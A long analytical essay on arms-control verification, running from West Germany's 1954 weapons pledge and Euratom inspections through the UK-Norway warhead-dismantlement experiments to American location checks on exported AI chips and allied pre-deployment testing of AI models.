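West Germany's commitment not to make nuclear weapons came from a declaration by Chancellor Konrad Adenauer in October 1954, not from Euratom. He promised that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. In return, the Western powers ended their occupation and admitted West Germany to NATO and to a new defence group, the Western European Union, whose other members were Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 1955 the union set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check compliance with the promise and with limits on some of West Germany's conventional weapons.

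The agency also monitored all members' stocks of major weapons on the European mainland, so West Germany was not the only country under inspection. It sent annual questionnaires, compared the answers with budgets and other records, and visited depots and factories. But it left forces under NATO command to NATO, and it did not monitor weapons that Britain kept at home. In 1957 the members signed a convention to give private companies legal protection during inspections. France never ratified it, so the agency could visit private factories only with their consent and after giving notice.

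France also refused to let anyone count its nuclear weapons. Under the union's rules, once a member on the mainland moved from experiments to producing such weapons, the union's council was to limit its stockpile by majority vote. France tested a bomb in 1960 and had nuclear bombers in service by 1964, but the council never set a limit. The agency did not check nuclear or biological weapons. The evidence that West Germany was keeping its promise not to make nuclear weapons came instead from Euratom, the IAEA, and the allied troops stationed across the country. The union lifted the last limits on West Germany's conventional weapons in the mid-1980s, and the agency had little left to do.

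### Whether equal rules made inspection easier to accept

Israel's leaders complained mostly about unequal treatment. They objected that the Americans inspected neither Egypt nor India, and that a foreign power was demanding entry to a plant it had not built. Under Euratom, a German company and its French competitor opened their books to the same inspectors under the same rules. This fits Kessler and Leider's finding that people do not resent a restriction both sides agreed to in advance.

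But Israel would probably have refused effective inspection on any terms, because it had a weapons plant to hide. Ben-Gurion dropped his demand for parallel visits to Egypt within weeks, which suggests that the demand was partly a way to gain time. Euratom's members also got more in return for accepting inspection. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States supplied them with reactors and enriched uranium and accepted Euratom's inspections in place of its own. France could accept equal rules because the Euratom treaty exempted its bombs, but it balked at the Agency for the Control of Armaments, whose rules covered them.

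Euratom's permanent inspection rights made disputes smaller. In 2004 the Commission ordered Britain, a member for three decades, to deal with an old nuclear storage pond at Sellafield where inspectors could not properly see or account for the material. Britain produced a plan, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. By contrast, in 1963 Kennedy had to put the whole American relationship with Israel in question to get three scientists into Dimona for a day.

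## The British-Norwegian experiments in checking warheads without revealing their design

Euratom's inspectors could weigh and sample civilian uranium, but their rights ended once a state set material aside for weapons. Confirming that an ally has destroyed a nuclear warhead means checking this kind of material. From 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, studied how an ally like Norway could do it.

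Inspectors who opened a warhead to check it would learn how to build one. Both governments would then be breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed states to help others get the bomb and forbids the others to accept help. The host also has secrets to protect from its enemies. Yet inspectors who see only a closed container cannot tell whether it holds a warhead or some other radioactive object. According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), a critical history of British research on the subject, an American study from the 1960s concluded that inspectors would almost certainly need to learn something about the design.

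Britain's Labour government promised in 1998 to develop ways of verifying nuclear reductions, and scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes British warheads, began by taking measurements as they dismantled an old type of warhead. In 2005 Britain offered to work with any interested state without nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and the UK-Norway Initiative began in 2007. Plant thinks domestic politics was part of the motive, because the government was preparing to renew its nuclear force against the wishes of many of its own MPs.

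### Dismantling a bomb in Torland

The two countries started with the dismantlement of a single warhead, which they considered the "easiest" task, according to Hoibraten (2011). They invented a nuclear-armed kingdom, Torland, and a republic without nuclear weapons, Luvania. Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one.

Norway played Torland, the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played Luvania, the inspecting country without nuclear weapons. Reversing their real roles made leaks less likely, since the hosts had no real weapon secrets to reveal, and let each country see the problem from the other's side. A source of radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the bomb's plutonium core. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a preparatory visit to a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and the main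 exercise in June 2009.

The inspectors first swept the empty dismantlement area with gamma-ray and neutron detectors, in case the hosts had hidden radioactive material there, and then sealed the area. They marked each seal with glitter scattered in glue, which formed a hard-to-copy pattern, and photographed it. Later they photographed the seals again and flicked between the two pictures on a screen, so that any change would show as movement. The scenario also included cameras on ceilings and unused doors.

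Over several days the hosts took the bomb apart out of the inspectors' sight, and at agreed points they presented the pit in a new sealed container. A device called an information barrier, which shows only a yes or a no, checked that the container held the declared material. The inspectors used ordinary detectors to confirm that every other container leaving the area held no radioactive material. These steps were meant to keep an unbroken record of where the pit had been, known as a chain of custody, until it reached a monitored store.

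Meanwhile the hosts practised managed access. They took the inspectors' phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector, shrouded sensitive equipment and read every page of the numbered notepads they had issued. They also supplied the instruments and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched. The Israelis at Dimona had controlled their American visitors just as tightly but allowed no instruments.

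Luvania reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. The teams also found plenty of faults:

- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal.
- Shrouds could have hidden stolen material or a shielded container.
- The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, and some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.
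- Torland could not judge requests one at a time, because several harmless facts might add up to a secret.

In December 2010 the countries took their natural roles, with Norwegian inspectors visiting an AWE site in Britain that had no part in real dismantlement. The British hosts were told to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts refused to hand over building plans or discuss how the containers were made, and their vague wording left the Norwegians unsure what the building was for. Fire and explosives rules cut the inspectors' time further. They left unable to identify the routes by which someone might remove material.

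The inspection failed, but Plant reports that it convinced Norwegian participants that British worries about security were genuine. The Norwegians had other reasons to trust the British. Inspectors who trusted their hosts less could not have drawn the same conclusion, because a cheating state would have imposed the same restrictions and given the same reasons.

### Turning a spectrum into a coloured light

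Each isotope of plutonium (a form of the element with a particular atomic weight) gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A germanium detector measures the energy of each ray that strikes it. Plotting the number of rays at each energy gives a spectrum in which the isotopes appear as peaks, and the sizes of the peaks show the proportions of the isotopes. A host may regard those exact proportions as secret.

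The British-Norwegian barrier sent the detector's signals to an electronic unit that analyzed them internally. The early version only checked for cobalt. By 2015 the unit could estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is much higher in weapons material than in spent fuel from a power station, and compare it with an agreed threshold. It then lit a green or red light and was designed to erase the data. If the threshold were ten to one, pits with ratios of 14 and 20 would both produce a green light, and the inspector would learn only that each ratio was above ten.

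In autumn 2012 the partners tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. The partners then improved the analysis and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, partly to estimate how often it would give a wrong answer.

If both sides trust the green light, the inspection comes close to the kind that, in Coe and Vaynman's theory, reveals only compliance and so always makes a deal possible.

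### Why both sides had to trust the same box

A coloured light is easy to fake, so the inspector has to worry that the host has rigged the box to show green whatever is in the container. The host has to worry that the box secretly stores the spectrum. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a process to address each worry. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. Certification gives the host confidence that the equipment is safe near a weapon and neither stores nor transmits secrets.

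Each process can undermine the other, because a host who examines the box to certify it also has a chance to alter it. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and stored it between uses. This access was tolerable because the equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon.

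Britain and Norway tried to design a box simple enough for both of them to understand. Together they built one prototype in each country, using standard commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module with a spare and then examine the one removed. A host who had doctored a module could not know whether the inspector would choose it. After the measurement, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

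They also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Programmers can read Ada fairly easily, but another program must translate it for the machine. Assembly code is harder to read but needs less translation.

Simplicity matters in an information barrier because nobody can inspect every part of a modern processor. Proposals to put information barriers on AI chips face the same difficulty. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids digital processing altogether. It measures neutrons that have passed through an object, and its circuit of separate analog components counts only those within chosen energy ranges, so the observer never sees a full spectrum.

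Vavrek and colleagues instead looked for signs of tampering in equipment that includes a computer. They imagined a host who removes a tenth of the radioactive material from each weapon and alters the software so that, during the inspection, it counts a random tenth of the gamma rays twice. Each weapon would appear whole, and the host could gradually build up a secret stock of the material.

To catch this, the inspector runs the equipment through a secret series of random settings before handing it over and repeats the series after getting it back. Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched detector will not give identical results. The inspector therefore compares the counts p and p′ from the two runs in each of J energy channels:

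χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

If chance alone explains the differences, the result should be close to 1. A channel that counted 100 rays in one run and 120 in the other contributes about 1.8, which is unremarkable in a single channel, but counts of 100 and 200 would contribute about 33. The method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried. But the team assumed that a real host could break most seals and locks without leaving a trace, and still described authentication as an open problem.

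Britain and Norway published the barrier's complete design and code, which let others look for mistakes. *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019), a Norwegian reassessment, found discrepancies in how the software measured peaks and concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) reported results that agreed well with those of an established program, except for some discrepancies when other radioactive substances were present. A host might exploit that weakness by deliberately adding such substances.

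### Proving that the object was a warhead

In the 2009 exercise, the information barrier confirmed the presence of "weapons-grade plutonium" four times, with cobalt standing in for the plutonium by agreement among the players. A real device could show that a container held the right kind of plutonium, but the host might have put spare plutonium inside and kept the warhead. Britain and Norway called this the initialization problem. Even a perfect chain of custody would not solve it, because it proves only that the object at the end is the same as the object at the beginning.

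The participants tried to reduce the risk that the host would present a substitute for the bomb by using documents that gave its serial number and history, but the host had written them. Measuring whether the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass would make a substitute more expensive for the host but would not rule one out.

Another approach is to compare each warhead with one known to be genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a successful trial of this method, using uranium and aluminium, and estimates that a dedicated facility could check a realistic warhead in under an hour. But inspectors would first need a genuine warhead. They might choose one at random from missiles on alert, since a government is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence.

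### The American partnership and LETTERPRESS

Britain had been working on the same problems with the United States since 2000, although neither government acknowledged it until years later. Because the Mutual Defence Agreement already let them share secrets, they could study highly sensitive questions in depth, as the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) notes. In 2011 they dismantled a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material at AWE's working plant in Burghfield. Even with this openness, the exercise showed how easily the participants' confidence could be disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Plant judges that Britain achieved far more with the United States than with Norway, and with far less publicity.

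The two partnerships came together in 2015, when Britain, Norway, the United States and Sweden began planning a larger exercise as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. The exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear bomber base in England, and used casings from a retired British bomb. LETTERPRESS was the first time the United States had done such research with states that had no nuclear weapons.

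According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the players followed warheads from removal from deployment to delivery for dismantlement, and also checked those that stayed in service. Starting the chain of custody at a military base could ease the initialization problem, because a warhead just removed from deployment is more likely to be real than one the host brings out of storage.

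Little detail about the results is public. In 2018 the four governments said they were writing an evaluation. Benz, Allen and colleagues gave an overview of the lessons in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) and considered the multinational inspection team a success. By October 2019, Plant had found no detailed public report like those from the Norwegian exercises. He noticed that the group had once promised a "model verification protocol" but later promised only "model verification strategies", and he suspected that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the weaker wording.

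ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported that the American government had described LETTERPRESS as one of many planned exercises. Plant doubted that Britain would pay for a repeat. He put the British budget for this research at £2 to £3 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of what the country planned to spend on nuclear weapons.

### Whether building the box together built confidence

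Reistad, a Norwegian participant, called the initiative "an equal, laboratory-based partnership" in a 2016 presentation, *Disarmament Verification*. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote in their 2015 report that designing equipment jointly can help ensure confidence between treaty parties. This is plausible, since people who have chosen every component and agreed on every calculation know where a trick could be hidden. The British also said that their Norwegian colleagues had challenged some long-held British opinions.

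After the 2009 exercise, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what they called obvious weaknesses in the technology, the procedures and the hosts' security. Researchers at King's College London, who worked with the initiative, distinguish confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief about the other side's intentions. The 2015 report warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence, which may have happened in 2009.

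The participants had little reason to cheat, and in 2009 they only pretended to authenticate and certify their equipment, so they never learned whether the joint design would survive a host determined to defeat it. From 2013 the initiative and King's ran exercises for students from six countries, including Russia and Egypt, to study how inspectors form their judgements. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, which presents some of that research, describes complete confidence in dismantlement as probably impossible, or at best very hard to reach.

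Joint development also gives the most assurance to those who took part. At a 2011 workshop in London attended by delegates from 12 other states without nuclear weapons, participants widely agreed that equipment all sides could trust still needed major development. A state that joined later could study the published design, but it would still have to confirm that the actual equipment matched it.

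## American checks on AI chips sold to friendly states

American checks on AI chips cover goods worth billions of dollars, and some buyers cheat, whereas participants in the British-Norwegian experiments had little reason to. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, so smugglers buy them in countries that can still import them, including several American partners. The US government wants to know whether the chips a friendly country buys stay there, and it usually needs that country's help to find out.

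### Why Washington controls chips

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Toshiba and Kongsberg built their machines beyond the reach of that law, but few makers of advanced chips could do the same. Chips are also easier to control than models, because a thief who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them.

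Smugglers still get many chips through. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert it.

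Estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain because investigators know only about the schemes they have caught, a little over ten so far. The research group Epoch AI makes one estimate from evidence of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and another from evidence of sales inside China. Every smuggled chip must go through both steps, so the two estimates can be checked against each other.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given model needs, but they also help whoever has the most chips, so controls can still slow a rival without stopping it.

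A buyer who needs an American licence must explain who will own the chips, where they will go and what they are for, and may not move or resell them without permission. American officials may also make an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Washington also asks governments to help. In March 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", in the words of Malaysia's trade minister in an interview relayed by Fortune (2025).

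### The AI Diffusion Rule and validated end users

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

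Every other country, including Israel and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, fell in between and faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, compares these countries to airline passengers who can upgrade to business class but never to first.

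Companies could get around the national limits by becoming validated end users, a status the Commerce Department had opened to data centres in 2024. An applicant describes its owners, customers and security, and American officials may visit the site and ask the host government for assurances that it will protect the technology. Once a data centre is approved, exporters can supply it without a new licence for each order.

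The Diffusion Rule created two versions of validated end-user status. A company from the United States or one of the 18 favoured countries could get approval for data centres worldwide, provided it kept no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group. A company from elsewhere could apply for one country at a time, for up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

Like the AUKUS exemption, validation rewards good controls with easier trade. It also gives inspectors a specific description to compare with what they find on a visit. But under the Diffusion Rule, a company's nationality determined how much it could gain, however good its security was.

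Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some of the security obligations for validated end users were to start in January 2026. Few of these checks began. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

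Exporters spent the eighteen months in between unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated a requirement dating from November 2023, that exporters needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China even when those companies operated elsewhere.

### Bargains with the Gulf states

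The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the Emirates had promised to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

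The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American companies would operate the data centres. An operator is present every day, as American custodians were at NATO's nuclear bases, and can notice missing servers sooner than a visiting inspector. But the operator also profits from the site and may be slow to report a problem that could close it.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the announcement did not specify them, so other allies could not tell from it whether the Gulf companies had accepted stricter terms than theirs.

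### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

The most important test of American checks in a friendly country involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS agents and Singaporean police then visited Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive.

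Singapore's police and customs service had opened their own inquiry into several companies that February. The police eventually gave the former Megaspeed executive a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning.

A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office describes near-empty offices and a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, puts the company's chip imports at $4.6 billion. Boxed chips do not prove smuggling, since a new data centre takes time to fill. The American criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

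BIS announced a new rule on advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

A US interim final rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

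In the five newly listed countries, buyers with an American parent company are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

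The rule also covers chips that never reach China, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

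Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. To apply this exemption, officials need to know what a customer does with the chips, which is much harder to check than their location.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' ownership. Commerce may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Congress once made a similar threat against CoCom's members but never carried it out.

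### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check companies in his country, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts firmly against businesses that use the country to get around them. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

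Wong also pointed out that sales records show little about where chips end up. Nvidia attributed 22% of its worldwide chip revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most went straight from the factory to other countries, because companies often place orders through Singapore offices. An official who mistook the 22% for imports would suspect a huge diversion that never happened, though ignoring the figure might mean missing a smuggler among thousands of legitimate orders.

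Malaysia formed a ministerial task force on chips after the American request of March 2025, and that July it began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. In June 2026, its customs officers searched a shipment in Kuala Lumpur airport's free trade zone. They found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips worth about $13 million, which the paperwork described as ordinary computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

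Five months later the United States put Malaysia on its list of risky destinations. The seizure was evidence both that smugglers used Malaysia and that Malaysian customs could catch them. If Washington considers only the smuggling, host governments have less reason to publicise what they find. The Commerce Department could avoid this by telling each listed government how to get off the list, just as the AUKUS partners knew which changes would earn them an exemption.

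In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had also secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Hidden trackers can catch a smuggler who would prepare for an announced visit. They can also embarrass a host government that learns about them from the press, particularly if the shipment was legitimate.

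### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip could also supply information about itself. The leading proposal, often called pinging, is to verify a chip's location by measuring signal delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

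The server then measures how long the answer took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a signal, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so if the signal went by fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. The true distance is usually shorter still, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

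If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China. Sanya, on China's southern island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and light needs at least 13 milliseconds for the round trip. The chip could still be in Malaysia rather than Singapore, however. The method works less well close to China. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei would need an answer in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou.

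The delay in a chip's answer is hard to fake because a smuggler can slow the answer down but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. But a false radio signal can fool a GPS receiver. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington policy institute IAPS, concludes that delay is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls. It estimates that a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because smugglers who extracted it could have a small computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

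A slow response proves little, since a busy network or a badly placed server could cause it, and a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off. When few chips have been smuggled, most missing responses may be false alarms, so officials would do better to look for patterns. If 900 chips from the same order stop responding in the same week, that is a good reason to visit.

### Inventories, audits and their costs

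Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared pinging with the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise describes five categories of checks: visits by inspectors, sending chips in for inspection, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pinging and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

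The CSET team looked for methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and pinging met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Inventory software is cheap and helps an honest owner find a missing server. But if a dishonest owner controls the computer that runs it, the record is no more reliable than the delivery papers that Toshiba Machine gave to Japanese customs.

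Inspectors can get strong evidence from a small sample. If an owner has sold 1,000 of a site's 20,000 chips, inspectors who check 60 serial numbers at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But inspectors have to visit the site, and the chips have to stay there after the inspection. According to Tom's Hardware, smugglers have removed chips from servers after inspections, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has been accused of setting up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits before shipping the chips on.

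The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspection never did better than pinging. Feldgoise still warned that pinging has serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious result. Because the two methods make different mistakes, using both reduces false accusations. Nobody knows how much smuggling the extra cost of evading these checks would deter.

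BIS has few people for either job. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. This shortage strengthens the case for an automated method that identifies where inspectors should go.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed attaching a text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

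Under Huizenga's text, the commerce secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, a periodic statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, pinging, or another method the secretary judges good enough. Requirements could differ by region and company, so Commerce could ask less of a close ally than of a country where smugglers are active. The secretary could also recommend looser export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms.

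By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for including a group of chip bills in it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators had not yet settled the final text, so chipmakers still had no legal duty to verify where their chips were.

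Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. If the owner knows the date, it can move incriminating equipment out or borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the act's wording supports the objection. Dimona's staff had weeks to prepare for each American visit. Commerce could fix this by requiring short notice in its regulations. Rehman also objects that the deadline for basic mechanisms has grown from 180 days to a year and that the secretary may, but need not, keep a register of chips and their locations. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes several checks that governments could introduce within about a year.

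### Objections to tracking and the replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but that the company never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster gave this account to MIT Technology Review and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. The CSET team's finding that pinging is viable is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory of a private meeting.

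Nvidia has publicly objected that its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A customer who fears that Washington could turn off its data centre may buy from someone else. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the bill forbids such features. The bill only prevents the secretary from requiring them under the act, and does not stop a company from adding one for other reasons. The bill also rules out requiring physical changes to chips for location checks.

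Tech Policy Press published a broader objection in May 2025, that a chip in Singapore may serve an American company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The objection is correct, and the November rule on remote access tries to address the problem by other means. A location check would still detect chips that leave the country, which is the offence American prosecutors have mostly pursued.

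Host governments object partly on grounds of authority. A location report from a data centre in Brazil would go to an American company or agency, and Brazil might have its own laws on where data can be sent. Huizenga's text allows flexibility in countries with such laws. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions and whether they will preserve global trust in American technology. Pinging cannot replace local police and customs officers, because someone must still investigate a chip that does not respond, and in Singapore or Malaysia only the host government can authorise a search.

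### Who checks the United States

American controls give partner governments few ways to check American conduct. Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States, and the licence exemption in the five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries covers only American companies. A partner might reasonably want to confirm that location software reports nothing except location. Britain and Norway addressed a similar worry by designing their information barrier together and publishing its code. Chipmakers could publish their location software too, and host governments could run some of the trusted servers so both sides would see the same results.

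Partners might also ask whether Washington follows its own policy. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H100, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A Malaysian official who turns away a Chinese buyer at Washington's request can fairly ask why an American company may sell to one. In July 2026 members of Congress tried to regain some control by moving to put three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act, into the defence bill. China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

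The partners have some leverage. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan supply essential chipmaking machines. In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica declaration, a political commitment to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, but the declaration gives none of them a right to inspect another's exports.

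Singapore's experience shows how little the Pax Silica declaration constrains the United States, its strongest member. Singapore signed the declaration as a trusted partner, and eleven months later the United States listed Singapore as a diversion risk. Singapore had already let American agents into Megaspeed's offices, but Pax Silica gave it no way to see the evidence behind the listing or to appeal.

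## Government testing of AI models across allied borders

American officials check on chips by asking what allied countries did with American goods. Model testing mostly works the other way, with allies examining American products, because American companies build most of the leading models. Britain's AISI has tested many of these models before their public release. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so companies grant it voluntarily and can withdraw it.

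### How Britain came to test American models

At an AI safety summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models, including for dangers to national security. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do this for Britain. The agreement did not specify how much access a company had to give, or how early. In a progress report in February 2024, UK AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

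The United States set up its own institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. In April 2024 the two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, promising to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. The memorandum did not cover the companies, so in August 2024 the American institute made separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to get access to their major models before and after release.

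The two governments' institutes then jointly tested two models before the end of the year, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Specialists from both governments worked on the same model, much as British and American weapons scientists compare results under the Mutual Defence Agreement. The institutes published a report on each model within weeks of its release.

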